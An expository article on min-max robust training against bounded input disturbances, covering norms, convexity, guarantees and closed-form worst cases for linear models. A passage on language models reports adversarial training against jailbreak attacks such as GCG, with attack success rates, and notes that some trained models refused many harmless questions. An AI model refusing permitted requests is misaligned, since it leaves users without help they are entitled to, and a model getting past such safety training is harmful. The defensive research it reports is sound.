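# Robust optimisation for learning: min-max training against bounded input disturbances, and why neural networks lose the guarantees of convex models

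## Learning from data whose inputs may be disturbed

Robust optimisation looks for the decision whose worst outcome is least bad over an uncertainty set, which is the set of values that the uncertain quantities might take. The user specifies this set instead of assigning probabilities to the values. In machine learning, the decision is a choice of model parameters and the uncertain quantities are the inputs. For example, a photograph may arrive with slightly different pixel values, or a spammer may swap a few words in an email. A disturbance, which most papers call a perturbation, is a change δ added to an input x, so that the model receives x + δ. The uncertainty set usually contains every δ up to some fixed size ε.

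For linear classifiers and support vector machines, min-max training comes with two guarantees. A formula gives the largest loss that a permitted disturbance can cause, and an algorithm can find the parameters that minimise this loss. Neural networks lose both guarantees in general. The reasons follow from elementary facts about losses, norms and convex functions.

### Scores, margins and losses

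A classifier assigns a label y to an input x, which is a list of numbers. With two classes, the labels are usually y = +1 (spam, say) and y = −1 (not spam). Most classifiers compute a score f(x), a single real number, and output its sign. A linear classifier has the score w·x + b, where w holds one weight per input number and b is a constant. A neural network passes the input through several layers, each applying a linear map and then a simple nonlinear function. The symbol θ stands for all the adjustable parameters, which are w and b in a linear classifier and the weights of every layer in a network.

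The margin is the label times the score, m = y·f(x), and is positive when the classification is right. With w = (2, −1) and b = 0, the input (1, 1) has score 1, so its margin is 1 if its label is +1. The disturbance (−0.4, 0.4) changes the input to (0.6, 1.4), whose score is −0.2, so the classifier misclassifies it.

A loss function converts the outcome into a penalty. Four of them recur in this subject, and for labels ±1 all four depend on the margin alone:

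| Margin m | 0-1 loss | Hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m) | Logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)) | Squared loss, (1 − m)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.31 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 4 |

The 0-1 loss counts mistakes, and here a score of exactly zero counts as a mistake. The statistician Abraham Wald already used penalties of 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949). The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is never below the 0-1 loss, so the share of mistakes is at most the average hinge loss. It reaches zero only at margin 1, so a correct classification with a smaller margin still has a positive loss. The logistic loss falls steadily as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Its extension to many classes, the cross-entropy loss, is the standard choice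 for neural networks. The squared loss comes from regression, where it is (y − f(x))². It fits classification a little awkwardly, since it gives a confident correct answer with margin 3 the same loss as a wrong one with margin −1.

Training means choosing θ to make the loss small. Ideally one would minimise the risk, the expected loss over all the inputs that the world might supply. Nobody knows that distribution, so, as Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019) describe in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, the learner minimises the average loss over n training examples instead:

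(1/n) · [L(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + L(θ; xₙ, yₙ)].

A model overfits when it fits its training examples closely but predicts badly on new ones. The common remedy is a regularisation term, which penalises large weights. But the average loss is computed only at the training inputs, not at points around them, so minimising it gives no direct protection against disturbances. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that minimising the average loss often produces models that small, deliberate changes to the input can fool.

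### The size of a disturbance

A bound on disturbances needs a measure of size, and the usual measures are norms. The ball of radius ε is the set of all δ whose norm is at most ε, and its shape depends on the norm. With only two input numbers one can draw it:

| Norm | How it measures δ | Ball of radius ε in the plane | Size of (−0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute entries | diamond with corners (±ε, 0) and (0, ±ε) | 0.8 |
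| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared entries | disc of radius ε | 0.57 |
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute entry | square with corners (±ε, ±ε) | 0.4 |

For the same ε, the diamond lies inside the disc, which lies inside the square. When ε = 0.5, the disturbance that made the linear classifier above fail is in the square but not in the other two. We therefore learn little from a claim of robustness unless we know both the norm and the radius.

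The gap between the norms widens as inputs get longer. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test collection, has 784 pixels. Changing every pixel by ε gives a disturbance of size ε in the ℓ∞ norm, 28ε in the ℓ2 norm and 784ε in the ℓ1 norm. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) reports that attacks under an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ bound alter all the pixels slightly and look like faint blurring, while attacks under an ℓ1 bound change a few pixels a lot and look like salt-and-pepper noise. The disturbed pixels must normally also stay within the valid range.

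None of these norms fully captures whether a person would consider two pictures the same. Mądry and colleagues use the ℓ∞ ball as a natural starting point and leave richer notions of similarity to later research. Norm balls are attractive partly because they are convex sets.

### Convex functions and convex problems

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A function g is convex if the segment between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. In symbols,

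g(ta + (1 − t)b) ≤ t·g(a) + (1 − t)·g(b)

for all points a and b and every t between 0 and 1. A convex problem is the minimisation of a convex function over a convex set.

In a convex problem, every local minimum is global. Suppose that *a* is a local minimum but some other permitted point *b* has a lower value, *g*(*b*) < *g*(*a*). By convexity, the value at a fraction *s* of the way from *a* to *b* is at most (1 − *s*)·*g*(*a*) + *s*·*g*(*b*), which is less than *g*(*a*) for every *s* above zero. There are therefore lower points arbitrarily close to *a*, which contradicts the assumption that *a* is a local minimum. This means that an algorithm that only searches for nearby improvements cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not global.

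The hinge, logistic and squared losses are all convex functions of the margin. For a linear classifier, the margin y(w·x + b) is linear in w and b, and a convex function of a linear expression is convex, so each loss is convex in w and b. Sums of convex functions are also convex, so training a linear classifier with any of these losses is a convex problem, with or without a convex regularisation term. The 0-1 loss is not convex because its value at a margin of 0 is 1, which exceeds one half, the average of its values at margins of −1 and 1.

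Even a network with two layers and one weight in each can have a non-convex training loss. Let its score be u·v·x, and train it with the squared loss on the single example x = 1, y = 1. The loss is (1 − uv)², which is 0 at u = v = 1 and at u = v = −1, but 1 at their midpoint, u = v = 0. The input and the loss function are as simple as before, so the non-convexity comes from multiplying one layer's weight by the other's.

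One further fact carries much of the theory of robust learning: the maximum of any family of convex functions is convex. Let g_δ be a convex function of θ for each δ, and let G(θ) be the largest value of g_δ(θ) over all δ in some set. For any δ and any two parameter choices θ and θ′,

g_δ(tθ + (1 − t)θ′) ≤ t·g_δ(θ) + (1 − t)·g_δ(θ′) ≤ t·G(θ) + (1 − t)·G(θ′).

The right-hand side no longer depends on δ, so the inequality also holds for the δ that makes the left-hand side largest, which means G is convex. (If no δ attains the largest value, the same argument works with the least upper bound.) The hinge loss is convex for the same reason, since it is the maximum of two linear functions of the margin m, 0 and 1 − m.

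Now let g_δ(θ) be the loss at the disturbed input x + δ. If the ordinary loss is convex in the parameters at every fixed input, then so is the worst-case loss, the largest loss that any permitted disturbance can cause. This holds however the loss varies with δ and whatever the shape of the uncertainty set. But the argument does not provide a way to compute the maximum, and Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) point out in their survey, *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, that the robust version of an arbitrary convex problem is in general intractable.

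### Concave functions and the search for a maximum

A function is concave if its negative is convex. Maximising a concave function over a convex set is the same as minimising its negative, so every local maximum is global. Linear functions are both convex and concave, so they are easy to maximise or minimise over a convex set.

Maximising a function that is not concave can be much harder, even if the function is convex. On the interval from −1 to 2, the function δ² has a local maximum of 1 at −1, but its global maximum is 4, at 2. A convex function on an ℓ∞ ball takes its largest value at some corner, and the number of corners doubles with each added dimension. For a 784-pixel image, the ball has 2^784 corners, or about 10^236.

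Special structure can still make such a problem tractable. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of maximising a convex quadratic function. This can be reformulated exactly as a convex problem over a single ellipsoid (a stretched ℓ2 ball), but it is NP-hard over a flat-sided body or the intersection of several ellipsoids, meaning that an algorithm with polynomial running time on every instance would prove P = NP. Linear classifiers are also tractable, because a disturbance δ affects their score only through the single number w·δ. The loss of a neural network is in general neither convex nor concave in the input, and no comparable simplification exists for networks as a class.

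The min-max problem in robust learning combines a maximisation over δ, to find the worst disturbance, with a minimisation over θ, to find the best parameters. Convexity in θ helps with the minimisation but not the maximisation.

### From Wald's minimax decisions to neural networks

Abraham Wald brought the idea of minimising a maximum into statistics. *Abraham Wald*, a biography in the online MacTutor archive, dates his definitions of loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules to a 1939 paper. He presented his general theory in the book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), where the statistician must act knowing only that the true probability distribution belongs to some class. In one of Wald's examples, an inspector must accept or reject a factory lot with an unknown share of defective units after examining a sample. A minimax rule has the smallest possible maximum risk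 over the class, and Wald interpreted the situation as a zero-sum game between two players. MacTutor records some dispute over how much he owed here to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games.

Modern robust optimisation deals with optimisation problems that contain uncertain numbers. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) names a 1973 paper by Soyster as the first published study. Soyster protected against the case in which every uncertain coefficient deviates at once, which is safe but gives a worse objective value. The field began to grow quickly only in the late 1990s, with work by Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski and by Laurent El Ghaoui and colleagues. They studied ellipsoidal uncertainty sets, whose size the user can adjust, and could use fast new algorithms for convex problems.

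Much of the appeal of worst-case problems was computational, since with a well-chosen uncertainty set they can be far easier to solve than problems with an explicit probability. Bertsimas and colleagues compared the two by choosing portfolios from ten risky assets using 300 past monthly returns. Solving eight versions of the problem with an explicit probability of loss took about 5.2 hours in total, while solving 600 worst-case versions took just under ten minutes. For two of the three uncertainty sets, the worst-case results were nearly as good, with the exact method lowering the probability of loss by at most 2 to 3 per cent.

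Robust methods for classification followed in the 2000s. Lanckriet and colleagues (2002) sought a linear rule that would work for every distribution with given means and covariances. Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2004), Shivaswamy and colleagues (2006), Globerson and Roweis (2006) and Trafalis and Gilbert (2007) proposed further robust classifiers, several of them for inputs with bounded errors. Meanwhile, security researchers had encountered a similar problem in practice. According to Biggio and Roli, Dalvi and colleagues showed in 2004 that a few well-chosen word changes could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping the message readable.

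Some researchers hoped that nonlinear models would do better. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked a detector of malicious PDF files, a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel, and their most aggressive strategy succeeded for only 0.025 per cent of the malicious files. They suspected that the model's nonlinearity protected it, although they had designed their attack with linear models in mind. Biggio's group then followed the gradient of the classifier's score. This simple search defeated both nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks, so the earlier failure showed that the attack was weak and revealed very little about the model.

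*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, released by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues in December 2013, made the subject famous. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network choose a different label, and found a hardly visible one for every image they tried. On AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Random noise was far less harmful. For one small network trained on MNIST, an average distortion of 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while Gaussian noise about five times as large caused only 5 per cent errors. The damaging directions are rare, so testing a model on random noise reveals little about its worst case.

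Many later papers, including *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), credit this work with first observing the phenomenon. Biggio and Roli object that the spam research came nearly ten years earlier. They are right about classifiers in general, but the 2013 work was the first to show how small a disturbance could fool deep networks that recognised images well.

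Linear models were no safer in these experiments. Szegedy and colleagues needed an average distortion of 0.062 to defeat a linear classifier on MNIST, almost the same as for the network. Stronger regularisation raised this to 0.14, but also raised the test error from 7.4 to 20 per cent. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like linear functions. Convex models therefore have an advantage in what one can compute about them, not in natural immunity to disturbances. Szegedy and colleagues had noted in 2013 that their search method would find the smallest harmful change exactly if the loss were convex, but finds it only approximately for neural networks.

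### Two other meanings of robustness

"Robust" has at least two other established uses in statistics and learning theory. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor distinguish these from their own use in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008).

Robust statistics is the study of how an estimate behaves when the assumed distribution is slightly wrong, typically because some of the data are outliers. Replacing the 5 in 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 500 raises the mean from 3 to 102 but leaves the median at 3. Hampel's influence function, a standard tool, measures how an infinitesimal contamination of the data affects an estimate. In robust statistics a small part of the data may be wildly wrong, whereas in robust optimisation, as the term is used in this subject, every input may be wrong, but only by a bounded amount.

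A learning algorithm is stable if removing one training example hardly changes the function it returns. Stable algorithms tend to perform about as well on new data as on their training data. Support vector machines are stable, and many kernel classifiers also have a finite influence function.

Xu and colleagues call robust optimisation "constructive rather than analytical" because it turns an existing algorithm into a more robust one, whereas the other two notions are used to assess an algorithm as it stands. This contrast is slightly unfair to statisticians, who often choose an estimator such as the median because outliers barely move it. The three notions differ more clearly in what may change and by how much.

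An extreme example of how much these notions can differ is an algorithm that ignores its training data and always returns the linear score 1000·x. Deleting a sample or adding an outlier changes nothing, so the algorithm is perfectly robust by both of the other standards. Yet a disturbance of −0.001 to an input of 0.0005 changes the score from 0.5 to −0.5.

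## The min-max problem and the guarantees it can give

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples. Min-max training replaces each loss in this average with the largest loss that a permitted disturbance of that example can cause. If U is the uncertainty set, the aim is to find the parameters θ that minimise

G(θ) = (1/n) · [max over δ₁ in U of L(θ; x₁ + δ₁, y₁) + … + max over δₙ in U of L(θ; xₙ + δₙ, yₙ)].

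Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues write the training problem in this form in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (2021). The inner maximisation searches for the worst disturbances at a fixed θ, and the outer minimisation searches for the best θ. Mądry and colleagues describe the inner problem as attacking a given network and the outer problem as training a robust one. Their formula uses an expectation instead of the training average.

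Each disturbance affects only one term of the sum, so the n maximisations are independent. The average of the separate maxima equals the largest average loss that the n disturbances could cause together, as Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) note in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*. If a limit applies to the total disturbance of the training set, as in some robust support vector machines, the inner problem can't be split this way.

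### Why the order of moves matters

The learner chooses θ first, and the disturbance may then depend on θ. Suppose there is one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, with score w·x, squared loss, and a disturbance δ to x between −0.5 and 0.5. If the learner could see δ before choosing w, it could always reach zero loss with w = 1/(1 + δ). In the min-max problem, it must choose w first. The loss (1 − w(1 + δ))² is convex in δ, so for any w it is largest at an endpoint. This worst-case loss is smallest at w = 1, where the loss is 0.25 at both endpoints.

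Training on random noise gives a different answer. If δ is −0.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the expected loss is 1 − 2w + 1.25w², which is smallest at w = 0.8.

| Weight | Loss at δ = −0.5 | Loss at δ = 0.5 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (best for noise) | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1 (best for the worst case) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The gap between random and worst-case disturbances grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a linear score has 784 weights, all equal to 1, and each pixel can change by ε up or down. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 28ε. If an attacker picks the signs, it moves by 784ε. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, uses this effect to explain adversarial examples, since a model that relies on many weak features is vulnerable to a disturbance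 that shifts all of them in the harmful direction at once. Some researchers prove guarantees against random disturbances, but the malicious case is the standard one, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022).

### Three guarantees

An evaluation guarantee gives the exact worst-case loss of one given model, or an upper bound on it. An optimality guarantee means that no other parameters in the model class have a worst-case training loss lower than the given model's by more than a stated tolerance. A generalisation guarantee uses the training data to bound the worst-case loss at new inputs.

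The literature does not always distinguish these guarantees. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) notes that "certified defence" may refer to training that minimises the worst-case loss, to measuring the share of test inputs on which a model is accurate and provably robust, or to running a check when the model is used and having it abstain if the check fails. Small examples show that the three guarantees are logically separate.

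Knowing the exact worst-case loss at one weight does not show that the weight is optimal. Take one training input x = 1 with label +1, disturbances of size up to 0.25 and the score w·x. At w = 1 the smallest possible margin is 0.75, so the worst-case hinge loss is exactly 0.25. At w = 2 the smallest margin is 1.5 and the worst-case loss is zero, so w = 1 is not optimal. The calculation also uses only one example, so it supports no claim about new inputs.

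An example with a guarantee of optimality alone is a bit more contrived. Let g be a large network with fixed weights, and let the score be g(x) + b, where the only adjustable parameter is b, between 0 and 1. Suppose every training label is +1. Raising b raises every margin under every disturbance, so b = 1 gives the smallest worst-case hinge loss, whatever g is. We therefore know the best parameter, but we don't know the worst-case loss because we don't know how low g can fall within the uncertainty set.

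To see a generalisation guarantee on its own, suppose we choose a classifier first and then draw 1,000 labelled examples at random. We count an example as an error if some permitted disturbance makes the classifier wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average strays from its expectation, the true error rate exceeds the sample error rate by at most 0.039, with 95 per cent confidence. This holds even if the classifier is bad or nobody can count its errors. If nobody can count them, though, both rates are unknown, and we get a usable figure only once an evaluation guarantee supplies one of them.

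*Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos) splits this error rate into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any disturbance. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted disturbance could push across the decision boundary. If these are 3 and 10 per cent, the robust error is 13 per cent. The natural error can be estimated from labelled data, so only the boundary error is hard to evaluate.

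### The convex argument, premise by premise

The case for min-max training of convex models has two premises and two conclusions:

1. One can compute the worst-case loss at any parameters, together with disturbances that cause it.
2. The worst-case loss is a convex function of the parameters.
3. So one can compute the best robust model, up to a chosen tolerance.
4. The worst-case training loss of this model bounds the harm that any permitted disturbance of the training points can do.

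Premise 2 usually holds because the ordinary loss is convex in the parameters at every fixed input. In that case the step to 3 is short. Let δ* be the worst disturbances at θ, let g(θ′, δ*) be the average loss at parameters θ′ under these same disturbances, and let s be its gradient at θ. (At a kink, any slope that keeps the line below the graph will do.) Then for all other parameters θ′,

G(θ′) ≥ g(θ′, δ*) ≥ g(θ, δ*) + s·(θ′ − θ) = G(θ) + s·(θ′ − θ).

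The first inequality holds because δ* is one of the permitted choices at θ′, the second follows from convexity, and the equality holds because δ* is the worst choice at θ. Each evaluation of the worst case therefore gives a linear lower bound on G that is valid for every model in the class. A cutting-plane algorithm collects these bounds, moves to the parameters that minimise their maximum, and evaluates the worst case again. If its best model so far has a worst-case loss of 0.31, and the maximum of the bounds is at least 0.30 everywhere, then no model in the class can improve on this one by more than 0.01.

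Another common approach in robust optimisation is to rewrite the whole min-max problem as a single minimisation, called the robust counterpart. For losses that are concave in the disturbance, duality theory turns the inner maximisation into a minimisation, which then merges with the outer one. For convex losses, this generally gives only bounds. Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues stress that the losses of neural networks are neither concave nor convex in the disturbance. They add that these reformulations often need new variables and constraints for every training example, which makes them poorly suited to the usual software for training networks.

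Conclusion 4 needs only premise 1, because the worst-case loss at any parameters is by definition at least as large as the loss under each permitted disturbance, however the parameters were found. The earlier network with score u·v·x, trained on x = 1 and y = 1, has a worst-case squared loss of (|1 − uv| + ε|uv|)² under disturbances of size up to ε. Like the ordinary loss, this is not convex in u and v. But at u = v = 1 with ε = 0.1 it equals 0.01, so no permitted disturbance of the training point can raise the loss above 0.01. If the problem were convex, we could also know that no better model exists.

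The hinge loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so with it the share of training points that some permitted disturbance can cause to be misclassified is at most G(θ). If G(θ) is 0.08 on 1,000 points, at most 80 of them can be misclassified this way. The logistic loss is 0.69 at margin zero, so with it the share is at most G(θ)/0.69.

Mądry and colleagues write that a small worst-case loss guarantees that no allowed attack will fool the network. That is correct for the true maximum, and a small upper bound on G(θ) would give the same guarantee, but a small lower bound would not. They estimate the maximum with a gradient search, which reports too low a loss if it stops at a disturbance that isn't the most harmful one.

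### Is a norm ball the right uncertainty set?

All three guarantees are relative to U, which nearly all the literature takes to be a norm ball. This choice is practical because a norm and a radius specify the set completely, anyone can check whether a disturbance belongs to it, and a guarantee for one radius covers every smaller radius.

According to Mangal and colleagues, critics consider the norm ball too weak because real attackers need not stay within the bound. They also consider it too strong because it lets attackers change every input number at will, which requires complete control over the model's input.

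The ball can also contain inputs whose true label differs from the original. Suppose the true label is the sign of x, and take x = 0.2 with ε = 0.3. The disturbed input −0.1 has the true label −1, but the min-max formula keeps the label +1 and so penalises a perfect classifier for answering correctly. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes "constant-in-the-ball" robustness, which requires the original label throughout the ball, from "exact-in-the-ball" robustness, which requires the true label of each disturbed input. The min-max formula uses the first because the true label of a disturbed input is usually unknown. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports "invariance attacks", which change an input's true label without changing the classifier's answer, and finds them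 inside balls where leading classifiers are provably robust.

Harmless physical changes can also fall far outside the ball. If a picture shifts sideways by one pixel, the values along a sharp black-and-white edge change by their full range, so the disturbance has an ℓ∞ size of 1, although a viewer would hardly notice it. Researchers have tried distances that model perception better, but projected gradient descent, the usual attack, has to project back onto the uncertainty set after every step. Liang and colleagues point out that this projection has no simple formula for most distances other than ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls are popular partly because they are easy to compute with.

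The choice of ε can also determine which model looks better. Suppose the smallest harmful disturbance for model A has size 0.029 on every input. For model B, it has size 0.032 on 60 per cent of inputs, and B gets the rest wrong even without a disturbance. At ε = 0.03, A's accuracy is 0 per cent and B's is 60 per cent. At ε = 0.028, A's accuracy is 100 per cent and B's is still 60 per cent. Liang and colleagues think accuracy at a preset radius is often a bad measure for this kind of reason, and recommend estimating the size of the smallest harmful disturbance for each input. These estimates describe a trained model more fully, but min-max training still needs a set of allowed disturbances.

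Defenders of the norm ball mostly concede that it is incomplete. Mangal and colleagues call robustness within it a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses, and argue that nobody can formalise the similarity of meaning that critics would prefer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, likewise describe it as a necessary but not sufficient condition, though one that at least let researchers compare methods numerically. Such robustness does seem to be a minimal requirement when the radius is too small for any true label to change, but not at larger radii, where even a perfect classifier would violate it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, worry separately that people may expect too much from the word "guaranteed", and count such expectations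 as a security risk in themselves.

### Other uncertainty sets, and the word vectors of language models

Some recent papers combine the familiar norms. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) limits the total change to an image to B and the change to any single pixel value to c. With B = 12 and no limit on single pixel values, an attack can turn twelve pixels from black to white. With c = 0.1, it must spread the same total over at least 120 pixels. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) gives every pixel value its own limit and caps the average absolute change at 4/255. Both sets of allowed disturbances are intersections of convex sets, so they are convex. For a linear score, finding the worst disturbance is still an easy linear problem.

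Text is harder because a language model reads discrete tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Interpolating between tokens is meaningless, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) remarks, but the model's first layer turns each token into a vector, so researchers disturb the vectors instead. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) writes this as a min-max problem. Given a harmful request, the inner maximisation changes each token's vector by at most ε in the ℓ2 norm to make a harmful answer as likely as possible. The outer minimisation trains the model to prefer a safe answer under this disturbance and to keep answering ordinary questions.

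The effect of a given radius now depends on the model's internal scale. If the next layer is linear, a network could double its word vectors and halve that layer's weights without changing any output, which would in effect halve the size of a fixed ball. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), which applies such training to the small language model GPT-2, avoids this by setting the radius to between 5 and 10 per cent of the average length of the word vectors.

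Fu and Wang used a fixed radius of 0.05 and then tested their models on real text. One of their attacks, GCG, searches for a string of tokens to append to a harmful request. Training reduced its success rate from 84.6 to 12.6 per cent on Vicuna-7B and from 74.6 to 7.4 per cent on Mistral-7B. The models also became much less useful. On ordinary instructions, a judge had preferred Vicuna's answers to those of a reference model 77 per cent of the time before training, but did so only 37 per cent of the time afterwards. For Mistral, the rate fell from 91 to 16 per cent. Fu and Wang prove a bound that improves as ε grows, but it applies only to simplified linear transformers that learn linear regression by minimising a surrogate loss, and not to the models in their experiments.

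Most of the disturbed vectors correspond to no text, and a small ball around one request leaves out most of its paraphrases. *MixAT* (2025) therefore also places balls around paraphrases of the request. With word-vector training alone, at least one attack on Zephyr-7B succeeded for 67.5 per cent of harmful requests, and with MixAT this fell to 15 per cent. The GCG attack succeeded for 12.5 per cent of requests against both versions, so the improvement was mainly against attacks that rephrase the request.

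Rando and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that training on internal disturbances yields no security that one can analyse formally. An image classifier should give different answers to different images, so it makes sense to ask about small changes to a given image. But a language model should never produce harmful output, whatever the input, so the attacks that matter are not confined to a ball around a particular request. The objection is hard to dispute as far as guarantees go, because even an exact solution of the word-vector problem would cover only texts whose vectors lie inside the balls, and an attacker may type anything. The lower success rates are real, but they are evidence only about the attacks that researchers tried.

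### Disturbing inputs and reweighting them

Distributionally robust optimisation also minimises a worst case, but its uncertainty set contains probability distributions. Suppose two training examples have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, so their average is 0.6. If either example's weight may rise from 0.5 to as much as 0.7, the worst weighted average is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.76. Only the weights change here, whereas the min-max problem above keeps every weight at 1/n and moves the inputs.

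A common way to limit the reweighting is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 have a divergence of about 0.082 from equal weights. Distributions in a KL ball around the training data give no weight to inputs outside the data, so the ball by itself offers no protection against disturbances. Balls in the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, do allow inputs to change.

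*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) combines word-vector disturbances with a KL ball. Its method, WARDEN, disturbs the vectors, then gives more weight to the examples with the highest resulting losses. Apart from a stabilising term, the worst-case weights are proportional to e^(loss/λ), so a smaller λ concentrates the weight on the hardest examples. In the two-example case, λ = 0.94 reproduces the weights 0.3 and 0.7. Adding the reweighting to an existing word-vector method lowered the average attack success rate on Mistral-7B from 44 to 21 per cent. On Llama-3-8B, one variant cut the rate to zero, but the model's score on a test of harmless questions fell to 65 per cent because it refused too many of them.

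## The worst disturbance of a linear model in closed form

A disturbance δ changes the score of a linear classifier by w·δ, so the worst disturbance moves the score as far as possible in the harmful direction. The dual norm of w measures how far that is.

### The dual norm

The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, is the largest value of w·δ over all δ of norm at most 1. It depends on which norm limits the disturbance:

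| Norm that limits δ | Dual norm of w | A δ that attains it | Value for w = (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1, the sum of the absolute weights | every entry is ±1, with the sign of its weight | 4 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | w divided by its length | 3.16 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞, the largest absolute weight | ±1 at the largest weight, 0 elsewhere | 3 |

For the ℓ∞ row, if no entry of δ exceeds 1 in absolute value, each product w_j·δ_j is at most |w_j|, and all the products reach this bound together when δ_j = sign(w_j) for every j. Hölder's inequality covers all three rows, and *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) uses it for the general case.

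Which weights are safest depends on the norm that limits the disturbance. The weight vectors (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have ℓ2 norm 2, but the first is twice as exposed to ℓ∞ disturbances (dual norm 4 against 2) and the second is twice as exposed to ℓ1 disturbances (2 against 1). Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, tested this on spam and malicious PDF files, where an attacker wants to change as few words or keywords as possible, which is roughly an ℓ1 limit. Of the five support vector machines they compared, the one that penalised the largest absolute weight lost accuracy most slowly as the number of changes grew.

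### From the margin to the worst-case loss

Let m = y(w·x + b) be the margin at the undisturbed input. At x + δ the margin is m + y(w·δ), which is at least m − |w·δ| because y is +1 or −1. A non-zero δ divided by its norm has norm 1, so |w·δ| is at most ‖δ‖‖w‖*, which is at most ε‖w‖*. So no permitted disturbance can push the margin below m − ε‖w‖*.

Some disturbance lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖*. There is a vector v of norm 1 with w·v = ‖w‖*, and the disturbance δ = −yεv has norm ε and changes the margin by −y²ε‖w‖* = −ε‖w‖*.

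The hinge and logistic losses never rise as the margin grows, so they are largest where the margin is smallest:

- worst-case hinge loss: [1 − m + ε‖w‖*]₊, where [a]₊ means the larger of a and 0;
- worst-case logistic loss: ln(1 + e^(−m + ε‖w‖*)).

The squared loss in regression depends on the residual r = y − (w·x + b), which a disturbance can shift by up to ε‖w‖* in either direction. The worst disturbance moves r away from zero by the full ε‖w‖*, so the worst-case squared loss is (|r| + ε‖w‖*)².

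Suppose w = (3, −1), b = 0, x = (0.4, 0.5), the label is +1 and ε = 0.1. The score is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, and the margin is also 0.7.

| Limit on δ | Worst δ | Margin | Hinge loss | Logistic loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no disturbance | (0, 0) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.095, 0.032) | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| ℓ∞ | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

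The same formula gives the size of the smallest disturbance that reduces the margin to zero, ε = m/‖w‖*. In the example, this is 0.175 for ℓ∞, 0.22 for ℓ2 and 0.23 for ℓ1. The accuracy of a linear classifier under the worst permitted disturbances is the fraction of test inputs whose margin exceeds ε‖w‖*. This accuracy is exact because the formula accounts for every permitted disturbance, whereas a test that tries particular attacks can miss a worse one.

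The worst disturbance of a linear classifier depends on w and the label but not on x, so one fixed pattern is the worst for every input with the same label. Goodfellow and colleagues show this with a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6 per cent on ordinary images and 99 per cent after they changed every pixel by 0.25 according to the sign of that pixel's weight. A human observer sees no obvious connection between the pattern and the difference between a 3 and a 7.

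### Why a convex loss is easy to maximise here

The hinge loss is convex in the disturbance, but a maximisation is a convex problem when its objective is concave, so convexity does not explain why the inner maximisation is easy. If the example input moves along δ = t·(−1, 1), the margin is 0.7 − 4t, and the hinge loss is 0 at t = −0.1, 0.3 at t = 0 and 0.7 at t = 0.1. A concave function with the same end values would be at least their average, 0.35, at t = 0, where the hinge loss is only 0.3.

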